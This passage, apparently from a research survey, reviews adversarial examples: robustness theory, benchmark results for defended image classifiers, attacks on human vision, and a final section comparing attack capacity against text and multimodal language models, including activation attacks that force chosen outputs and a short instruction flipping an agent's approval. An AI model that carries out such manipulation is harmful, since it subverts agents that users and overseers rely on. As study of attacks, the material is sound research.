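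Even ordinary learning is hard at this stage, so the last step makes it easy by adding one more value to each input, equal to 0 for the first class and to a small number ρ for the second. A linear classifier quickly learns to use this value, but an attacker can erase it with a change of length ρ. A number of examples proportional to n is enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a classifier that withstands changes even slightly longer than ρ.

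Neither the proof nor the theorems on data, model size and training rely on an unproven hardness conjecture.

The result covers only algorithms that work through averages. This excludes, for example, the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. Bubeck and colleagues expect this rule to fail as well, because an input's distances to the two classes follow almost the same distribution. The robust classifier also withstands only small changes, up to roughly √(log n). Ignoring constants, this is 3.5 for n = 150,528, while a typical input has a length of 388.

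It is unclear whether the classes of photographs are hidden in something like this way. Bubeck and colleagues call proving a similar result for natural distributions the most important open problem, and they note that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

### How large a network must be

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. If the correct outputs are +1 and −1 and L is 2, an attacker needs a change of length at least 0.5 to move an output from +1 to 0. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that fits N noisy examples must have

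L ≥ C·√(N·n/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The constant C depends on the noise and on how closely the network fits. Inputs have a length of about 1, and "fits" means that the training error is below the noise level, so the network has memorized some of the noise. The inputs must also satisfy a form of isoperimetry, under which any function with a small L takes nearly the same value on most inputs.

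The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips.

1. Fix one function before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, it cannot be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another. One of those two sets has a probability of at most about exp(−n/L²).
2. About half the examples require the function to take that rare value. The chance that it fits all N examples is therefore at most about exp(−N·n/L²).
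3. After fine rounding, a network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) functions, ignoring logarithms. If p is well below N·n/L², probably none of them fits.

A network with about N parameters can memorize the labels, but its L must be at least about √n. Keeping L constant requires about N·n parameters. In simple cases that many are also enough, since one can place a smooth bump around each training point using N·(n + 1) numbers in total.

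| Dataset | Training images, N | Parameters needed, counting every value in an image | Parameters needed if the dimension is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁷ |

The last column replaces n with 20 because images may lie near a surface with far fewer than n dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller number. The value 20 is only an illustration. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. ResNet-50 has about 2.6 × 10⁷ parameters, which is just enough for ImageNet if the dimension is 20 but too few by a factor of about 7,500 if it is n.

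Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They used the full collection of 14 million images and assumed a dimension in the thousands. If the dimension is instead 40, an estimate they cite, the requirement falls to 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, which some of those networks already met. They call their calculation "highly speculative", and the MNIST evidence is equally imprecise. Mądry and colleagues found that robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters, while Bubeck and Sellke predicted 10⁶ to 10⁷. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns the fit to training data and ℓ2 changes.

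The factor n in the law comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption, and Peter (2026) reports in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that the bound then shrinks to about √(N/p). Relying on isoperimetry is a serious weakness for photographs, since the searches on CIFAR-10 found error regions that grow far more slowly than regions in an evenly filled cube. Peter relaxes the assumption without dropping it entirely. If a dataset mixes several groups of inputs, for instance, the bound can depend on how concentrated the groups are on average, whereas the original proof used the least concentrated group.

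The law also requires noise in the data. It does not apply if training stops before the network fits that noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the law, which applies to the small network too.

Another objection is that L measures only a network's steepest point, so a network could break the smoothness requirement in a few unusual places and still be robust on nearly all real inputs. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) answers this with a version for classifiers that uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It shows that, for a classifier that fits noisy data, this distance is at most about √(p/(N·n)) when n is large. Here p is the logarithm of the number of available classifiers, which corresponds roughly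 to the number of parameters. Keeping the average distance from shrinking as n grows therefore again requires p to be about N·n. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances and better test accuracy.

Two models can have the same number of parameters and fit the same data, and only one of them be robust. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) shows this for two simplified kinds of network. In a random features model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. For many common activation functions, this model's sensitivity to small changes in its input grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), however many parameters it has. The neural tangent kernel model approximates a very wide network by a linear function of its weights. If its activation function gives the same output for a value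 and its negative, the model becomes robust once its number of parameters, p, reaches about N·n.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with piecewise linear activation functions obey it even when their weights are unlimited. Up to a logarithmic factor, their L is at least about √(N/width), so a smooth fit needs roughly one neuron per example.

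### Fragility before training

Engineers usually start a neuron with n inputs at random weights of about 1/√n, which keeps its output at the same scale whatever n is. The worst shift of size ε per input then moves the output by about ε·√n, by the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) extends this kind of calculation to networks with many layers. Under its conditions, a shift of about 1/√n per input value is enough for a successful attack.

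By this rule, the MSE needed for an attack should fall 39-fold between 64-pixel and 400-pixel images. In the most robust networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested, it fell 6- to 23-fold. The drop may be smaller than predicted because training aligns the weights with the images, so the ordinary signal also grows with n, as Tanay and Griffin pointed out.

Other theorists study random networks without relying on a linear approximation. In a random linear classifier with n-dimensional input, an input's score is typically 1/√n of the largest score an input of that length could have. A change of about 1/√n of the input's length therefore flips the sign, and for a 224×224 colour image that is 0.26%. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) describes how this result was extended to deeper networks. Daniely and Shacham proved it for networks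 of fixed depth in which each layer is narrower than the last, and showed that gradient descent with small steps finds the attack. Bartlett and colleagues removed most of the restriction on width and needed only one gradient step. Montanari and Wu then removed the remaining restriction on width.

Daniely's theorem covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The random weights in the first layer are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating them produces an equally likely network. The proof can therefore keep the network fixed and rotate the input instead, applying the same rotation to the list of numbers at each position. With a suitable activation function, half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one. By an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite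 sign. Since a small rotation moves the image only a short distance, a small change to the image can then flip the output's sign.

The dimension in this theorem is the number of values at each position. For an ordinary colour image that number is 3, and the bound is useless. If the first layer takes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each position has 768 values, but a 99% guarantee may still require a change of up to 47% of the image's length as a vector. The bound is much better when the patches differ from one another as much as random ones do. Unlike the earlier proofs, Daniely's proof does not give a way to compute the attack.

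An untrained network is not a useful classifier, so these theorems do not explain why a good classifier fails. They do show that a network can be fragile before training, in which case training has to remove the fragility.

### When gradient descent prefers a fragile solution

Ordinary training rewards correct answers but not distance from the decision boundary in image space. For example, suppose there are N training inputs of length √n, all perpendicular to one another, with labels of +1 and −1. Gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the largest-margin solution, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every training input then lies √(n/N) from the boundary. Yet any two inputs are √(2n) apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any change to them shorter than half that distance. For n = 3,072 and N = 100, a change of length 5.5 is enough to reach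 the linear classifier's boundary, while the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands changes of up to 39.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that two-layer networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs end up fragile. A linear classifier cannot do better on such data, but robust two-layer networks that fit it do exist. Training misses them because it prefers a large margin, which theorists often credit for good performance on new data. The margin is measured relative to the size of the network's weights, and maximising it can favour a solution that lets an attacker push against many training examples at once.

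Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, found the same behaviour for inputs that form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The trained network classifies new inputs well but is fragile, even though a robust network exists. Adding parameters does not fix this, so the obstacle is different from the one Bubeck and Sellke identified.

Photographs are far from perpendicular to one another, since most share smooth areas and similar lighting, and modern image networks have many more than two layers. The proofs also concern ordinary training. Adversarial training optimizes a different objective, so the proofs do not imply that it will fail.

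Bastounis and colleagues describe tasks on which some perfectly accurate networks are robust and others are fragile, even though their parameters can be arbitrarily close. Accuracy on a test set would not distinguish the robust networks from the fragile ones.

### Explanations that do not start from dimension

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice, and that a small change to the image can reverse these patterns. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them. To test this, the team altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, relabelled the image with that class and trained a new network on the results. Nearly all the labels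 looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. It must have learned patterns from the alterations that also predict the class of real images.

If such patterns improve accuracy, giving them up has a price. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task where one can calculate it. The first value of an input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each other value leans towards the label by only 3/√n, with noise of standard deviation 1. Adding up the weak values gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 6/√n makes them look exactly like values from the other class. For n = 150,528 that is a shift of 0.015. If a classifier has accuracy 1 − δ on unaltered inputs, its accuracy under this attack is at most

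0.95·δ / 0.05 = 19δ.

A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore keeps at most 19% under the attack. One that uses only the first value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Dimension still matters indirectly, because the required shift shrinks as n grows.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in this task because the attack makes almost all of the evidence point to the other class. It may be avoidable for real photographs. Yang and colleagues found that sampled images from different classes are more than twice the usual limit on perturbation size apart, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

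A more recent explanation is that adversarial examples result from the way networks store information. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in a layer and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. Small changes to many unrelated features can then add up to a large change in one that matters. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that in small artificial networks, changing the overlap changes robustness, and adversarial training changes the overlap. In ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, they showed only that adversarial training changes the overlap.

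### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A network with too few parameters should fail under attack even on its training images, while one with too little data should fail mainly on new images. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but failed on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data, at least for that network and perturbation budget. A stronger test would train the same network on more images, with or without labels.

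One can test whether training itself tends to produce fragile solutions by starting with a robust network and continuing ordinary training on the same data. If the network becomes fragile, the cause cannot be that the data or the network's size made a robust solution impossible, because the network started with one. Gilmer and colleagues found that even a perfect network developed adversarial examples when trained this way on their concentric spheres. The same experiment on photographs would be informative, although a return of fragility would also fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, since ordinary training reinforces any pattern that improves accuracy.

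The computational explanation is much harder to test. An efficient method that produced a robust image classifier would refute it for images, but years of failed attempts to find one are only weak evidence for it.

It is also difficult to tell whether adversarial examples come from predictive patterns or from overlapping features. The relabelling experiment supports predictive patterns, because a new network should learn little about real photographs from alterations that only exploit another network's internal overlaps. But two networks trained on the same images may arrange their features in similar ways, so the overlaps could carry over too. Gorton and Lewis's result for ResNet-18 fits both accounts, since a network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer features to store, and they need to overlap less. A more decisive experiment would reduce the overlap directly in a full-sized image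 network, with the same training images and no adversarial training. If overlap is the main cause, the network should become more robust while still using the same patterns.

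## How robust the best-defended classifiers and human vision are

The most robust networks on public record fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of attacked ImageNet photographs. Those figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every defended network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 networks listed there with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

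| Images and budget | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy | Best accuracy of an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Networks with ordinary training score at or near zero under the same attacks, so the defences help a great deal. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of about 47% on CIFAR-10, measured with older attacks. But at the ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks still defeat the leading network on about one in five of the images it classifies correctly without an attack. The ImageNet budget is only half as large as the CIFAR-10 budget.

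Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy. Much of the gap between the second and last columns arises because the undefended record-holders use better designs, so Bunzel also compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same design. On ImageNet, the defended networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

### Why a benchmark score is an upper limit

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a package of four attack methods. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might defeat a network on more of the test images. Establishing a lower bound requires a certificate of robustness.

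Measured robustness has often been much higher than true robustness. In the tests that introduced AutoAttack, nearly all the published defences scored lower than their inventors had reported. RobustBench restricts its entries to exclude defences that merely leave an attacker without a useful gradient.

All four leading models in the table use MeanSparse, which is added to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. On CIFAR-10, it raised the record from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack designed against MeanSparse might reduce that gain.

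### A projected ceiling near 90%

The previous record, 73.7%, came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss to the formula

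L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. It was 0.56 for one of the best image generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

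They estimated that reaching even that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. This is nearly a billion times the computation used to train their own best network.

The formula worked well at ordinary scales. According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for its training data, and a network less than a third of the size, trained with the same computing power on more images, beat it by about one percentage point. Extending the formula across nine further orders of magnitude is much riskier. All the networks also shared one basic design and one training recipe, so the 90% ceiling applies only to that method, whereas the estimates from concentration of measure were meant to apply to every possible classifier.

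Progress since then has been slow. MeanSparse added 1.6 points later in 2024, and Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard from 2025 or 2026. Training on more ordinary data probably won't bring rapid progress either. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and found that ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by only about 3.2% on average. It used attacks such as random noise, masks and changes of style, which are much easier to withstand than a search for the worst possible change.

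### Attacked images that also mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether a perfect score is possible. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of those images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time.

The team called an image valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

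Three raters from the research team are too few to establish the exact number, and they also made mistakes on the unaltered pictures, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. But the result shows a weakness in the benchmark, because a network that labeled these images exactly as people do would lose points.

It also casts doubt on some of the reassuring measurements of distance between classes. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are far enough apart to suggest that no change within the budget could alter what a picture shows. If the raters are right, some changes within the budget do alter it, and the sample contained no pictures like those the attack produced.

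Assuming people would correctly classify the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the ceiling from their formula, but the match may be a coincidence. The images were altered to fool the network, so 90.5% does not measure how accurate people would be under an attack aimed at them. The figure would probably also change with a different network, since attacks on more robust networks tend to mislead people more.

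### The images that a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues propose an explanation for why networks remain so much less robust than people. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if the manifold for "cat" extends in nearly every direction of the image space, every image of a dog must lie close to it.

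To sample the set, they start from an image of random static and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that it sees a cat. They repeat this from many starting images and measure how the results vary. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, the effective dimension is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

This equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and n if the images vary equally in all n directions.

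The set for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with 94.8% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class had about 10. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the set for an ordinary ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave a similar result, and its set for a string of random letters was as high-dimensional as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

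A simple model shows how dimension could affect distance. Suppose the set is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of possible images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

1. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared. The ellipsoid has no extent in n − d directions, so each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance.
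2. In the other d directions together, a random image lies about √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre. The ellipsoid itself covers about R of that distance, and only the rest counts.

With n = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as that between two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, simulations give about 50, but the formula gives only 11 because it treats a very uneven ellipsoid as a ball.

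Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay farther from those sets. In the most robust networks the effective dimension averaged about 250, still some 25 times that of photographs. It was much lower for a few classes, whose samples began to look like real objects. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses from static, with effective dimensions of 80, 133 and 140. In nearly all other cases the samples looked like noise to a person. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

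High dimension alone does not put a set close to every image. A tiny ball can have all 3,072 dimensions and almost no volume. If R is close to zero in the formula above, the squared distance is 512 even when d = n. The paper sometimes describes a high-dimensional set as filling nearly all of image space, which cannot be true of every class because a network cannot be more than 90% confident of two classes at once. The ten sets therefore do not overlap, and at most one can fill more than half the space.

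The ellipsoid model also falls well short of explaining actual attacks. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a change with a squared ℓ2 length of about 3, far less than the model's squared distance of 50. Something else must bring real networks' boundaries so close to real images.

Another difficulty is that part of the correlation between dimension and distance may come from the sampling method. The samples start as static, which varies equally in all directions. A fragile network confidently classifies static as "cat" after a very short move, so the samples are still mostly the original static and their effective dimension is bound to be high. A robust network requires a longer move, which leaves more room for the samples to become alike. The researchers repeated the distance measurement for one class, starting from real photographs instead of static, and the results for the different networks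 agreed closely. That check supports their distances, but they did not report the same check for the dimensions.

The comparison with people is also uneven. A person will accept as a cat a photograph of one with any faint pattern of noise added, as well as drawings and other unusual pictures, but the collection of photographs contains none of these. The 90% threshold also excludes many pictures that the robust networks recognize, since their confidence on a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image is typically only 60–70%. The threshold for CLIP was stricter still, requiring a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, while a real photograph that fits a simple description typically reaches about 0.3.

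Finally, adversarial training might both lower the dimension and improve robustness without the lower dimension causing the improvement. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% although its effective dimension was between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, so considerable robustness is possible without a low dimension. A direct test would be to train a network to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing it any attacked images, and see whether it became more robust. If it did, much of the problem would come from current training methods, because the dimension of these sets, unlike the number of pixels, depends on the network.

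### Attacks on human vision

Bubeck et al. and Nakkiran cite human vision as evidence that a robust classifier can exist. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar et al. (2018) argue that if the brain resists a class of adversarial examples, engineers know that a mechanism for resisting them exists. If it does not, they add, engineers should perhaps stop trying to build robust classifiers and concentrate on systems that stay secure when a classifier fails.

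They tested this by attacking ten networks at once, on the theory that a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool a person. To make the networks more like human vision, they added a first layer that blurs an image towards its edges, as the eye does. They altered pictures of cats to be classified as dogs, spiders as snakes and broccoli as cabbage, or the reverse. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing.

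Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. Any noise might have that effect, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same pattern of changes turned upside down, which hardly affects networks. Of the 35, 22 did worse with the pattern the right way up. In another test, neither of the two permitted answers was correct. People shown an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

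People with unlimited time usually still recognized the original object. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons. The brain has many feedback connections that the networks lack, and these may make people more robust when they have time to use them. Or people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to different changes, which an attack on a network without feedback does not produce.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that attacks slightly influenced people's choices even without a time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one copy attacked towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. People's preference shifted when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", so they were not simply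 choosing the more distorted copy. Changing pixel values by just 2 of the 255 steps had a measurable effect.

But the effect was slight. At that size, people chose the answer the attack favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that the attackers had not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to classify a single attacked picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps. So these attacks influence human perception but don't usually change what people see.

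Other experiments have found less agreement between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details. People had often made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

Adversarial images mislead people more easily when they are made by attacking a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), as Bartoldson and colleagues recount, found this by altering detailed ImageNet photographs by a small ℓ2 distance. Giving people more time to look did not always help. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding in monkeys by Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), where images designed with adversarially trained networks influenced the responses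 of neurons in the animals' brains.

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues used four robust ImageNet networks to test whether networks become more like people as they become more robust. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which had confident but different labels from two of the networks, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's label matched people's choices on about half of the pictures made to target it, although people agreed well with one another.

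That result is less damning than it looks, because the average over the four networks had to be 50%. When two networks disagree and a person must choose one of their answers, exactly one network matches that person. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these 17 networks were no closer to human judgement.

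Hoak, Li and McDaniel likewise found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision across 144 models. Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within a small distance of each training image, so a network can be robust on photographs and still classify more unusual images differently than people do.

### How thoroughly anyone has tested people

No experiment has attacked a person the way AutoAttack attacks a network. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so researchers design image changes that fool networks and hope they also fool people. A network tested only with attacks designed on other networks can look much more robust than it is. Reznik and colleagues, following a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, think each person may have weaknesses of their own that such tests never find.

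An attacker can also search without a gradient, by trying many changes and checking the response to each. Reznik and colleagues made their pictures this way, testing 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 candidates per picture. Their participants judged about ten pictures a minute, so a person would need about 18 hours to judge that many candidates, and the answers would be much cruder than a network's exact probabilities. Estimating a gradient by changing one value at a time would be even slower. A single step for a 224 × 224 colour image would take more than ten days without a break, and the person's attention and judgement would change in the meantime.

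The closest substitute so far is a network fitted to a particular brain. In an experiment described by Veerabadran and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict how face-sensitive neurons in macaques respond, then used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, but the alterations were easy to see. A more accurate model of one person's visual system would allow a much stronger test, using changes too small to notice.

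Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can resist the attacks that defeat ordinary networks, at least when it has time to look. It is weaker evidence against the claim that every classifier has adversarial examples, because no one has attacked human vision with full access to it and the ability to compute its gradients. The best networks scored 75% and 62% against attackers who had both, so a fair comparison with people is not yet possible.

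## Text-only models compared with models that take in images

When researchers attacked the same model through text and through images, neither channel was consistently safer. This counts against the common claim that a language model is safer if it reads only text. The usual reasons for that claim are that a text is a much smaller input than an image and that nobody can change a word by an invisible amount. The first is true of short texts, and the second makes some attacks harder.

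### Counting the attacker's options

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A choice among N possibilities carries log₂ N bits, so choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits. In an image, an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can raise or lower each pixel value by up to eight steps or leave it alone, which gives 17 possibilities, or 4.1 bits.

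| What the attacker controls | Number of choices | Bits per choice | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 16.6 | 17,000 |
| Text of 37,000 tokens | 37,000 | 16.6 | 615,000 |
| 224 × 224 colour image, changes up to 8/255 | 150,528 | 4.1 | 615,000 |
| 1920 × 1080 screenshot, changes up to 8/255 | 6.2 million | 4.1 | 25 million |

A text about as long as a short novel therefore offers as many options as the small image. A text would need about 1.5 million tokens to match the screenshot.

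These totals count an attacker's options, but many of the options in an image may make little difference to the model. Software often shrinks a large picture before a vision encoder, a network that processes images, converts it into a series of vectors called image tokens. Shrinking the screenshot to 224 by 224 pixels leaves 2.4% of its values and cuts the attacker's 25 million bits to about 615,000. The encoder may ignore much of what remains. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP confidently matches to one description vary in nearly every direction. Most changes therefore probably have little effect on the match.

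The text attacker in the table can also write anything, while the image attacker can make only nearly invisible changes. If the text attacker could only swap words for synonyms, and every word had three interchangeable ones, the 17,000 bits would shrink to 2,000. An image attacker who could change the small picture in any way would have 1.2 million bits instead of 615,000.

A harmful result may require changing very few bits of an agent's output. Making an agent click "approve" instead of "reject" changes one bit, and a plain instruction of ten tokens, or 166 bits, may be enough to do it.

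### How much output an attacker can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured influence directly on small language models of the time, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A language model first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, which Fort calls activations. He changed the vectors of the first a tokens, using the gradient, until the model produced a random string of tokens that he had chosen in advance. The longest string he could force in half of his attempts was

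t_max = κ · a,

where κ is a constant for each model. It was 24 for the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 70 million parameters, and 128 for the one with 1.4 billion. One altered vector could thus dictate 128 tokens of output.

On the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about eight tokens to force one token of output, whereas one vector controlled 24. A vector therefore gave about 200 times as much control as a replaced token. Per bit of input, however, replacing tokens was more effective. A vector of 512 16-bit numbers holds 8,192 bits, and the 24 tokens it controls are worth about 378. The attacker therefore needs about 22 bits of input per bit of output with a vector, compared with 8 when replacing tokens.

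Fort takes this as support for the idea that adversarial examples arise when the input has many more dimensions than the output, and he calls tokenization "a very powerful defense". The experiment is weaker evidence for that idea than it looks, because he put no limit on the size of the changes to the vectors, so they were not small perturbations. The figure of 22 also assumes that all 16 bits of each number matter. If only six mattered, the two channels would be equally efficient. The test was also bound to favour vectors, because an attacker who picks one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce at most 50,000 different outputs and so cannot dictate an arbitrary string of two tokens. An attacker who wants one particular action does not need to dictate long random strings. At Fort's rate, 1,000 tokens of text would still control about 120 tokens of output, which is longer than many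 commands.

Later work on text compression reproduced the main measurement. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for a single input vector from which an unmodified model could reconstruct a given text with at least 99% of tokens correct. For random words, they reached 72 tokens on Pythia-410M and 139 on Pythia-1.4B, compared with Fort's 70 and 128. Capacity again grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) obtained hundreds of correct tokens from two vectors in a single pass through the model.

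Newer results weaken the idea that dimension alone determines the amount of control. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Kuratov and colleagues fitted 160 tokens of prose into one Pythia vector and 512 into one Llama vector. The difference is smaller for random words (139 and 316 tokens), where a model's skill at predicting prose does not help.

Fort warns that models with vision may be vulnerable to attack because image tokens enter as vectors, bypassing the vocabulary. But an attacker who alters pixels cannot choose those vectors freely, because the vision encoder determines which ones an image within the perturbation budget can produce. None of these experiments included a vision encoder.

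### Concentration of measure in text

The impossibility theorems do not exempt text. The result of Mahloujifar and colleagues for images with independent values holds for any n independent symbols, including words, because it rests on an inequality of Talagrand's that covers them all:

P(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / P(S).

Here S can be any set of inputs, such as those a classifier gets wrong, and S_b contains every input from which an attacker can reach S by changing at most b symbols. The number of changes needed grows as √n and does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. For a classifier with a 1% error rate on texts of 1,000 independent tokens, changing 96 tokens is enough to cause an error on 99% of texts. For texts of 100,000 tokens, 960 changes are enough, so the share of tokens changed falls from 9.6% to about 1%.

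A simple case comes close to this bound. Suppose half the vocabulary is "red" and half "blue", and each of a text's 1,000 tokens is equally likely to be either. Suppose also that a classifier errs only on the 1% of texts with the most red tokens, which have at least 537. Even a text with only 463 red tokens, fewer than in 99% of texts, can be turned into one the classifier gets wrong by replacing 74 blue tokens with red ones.

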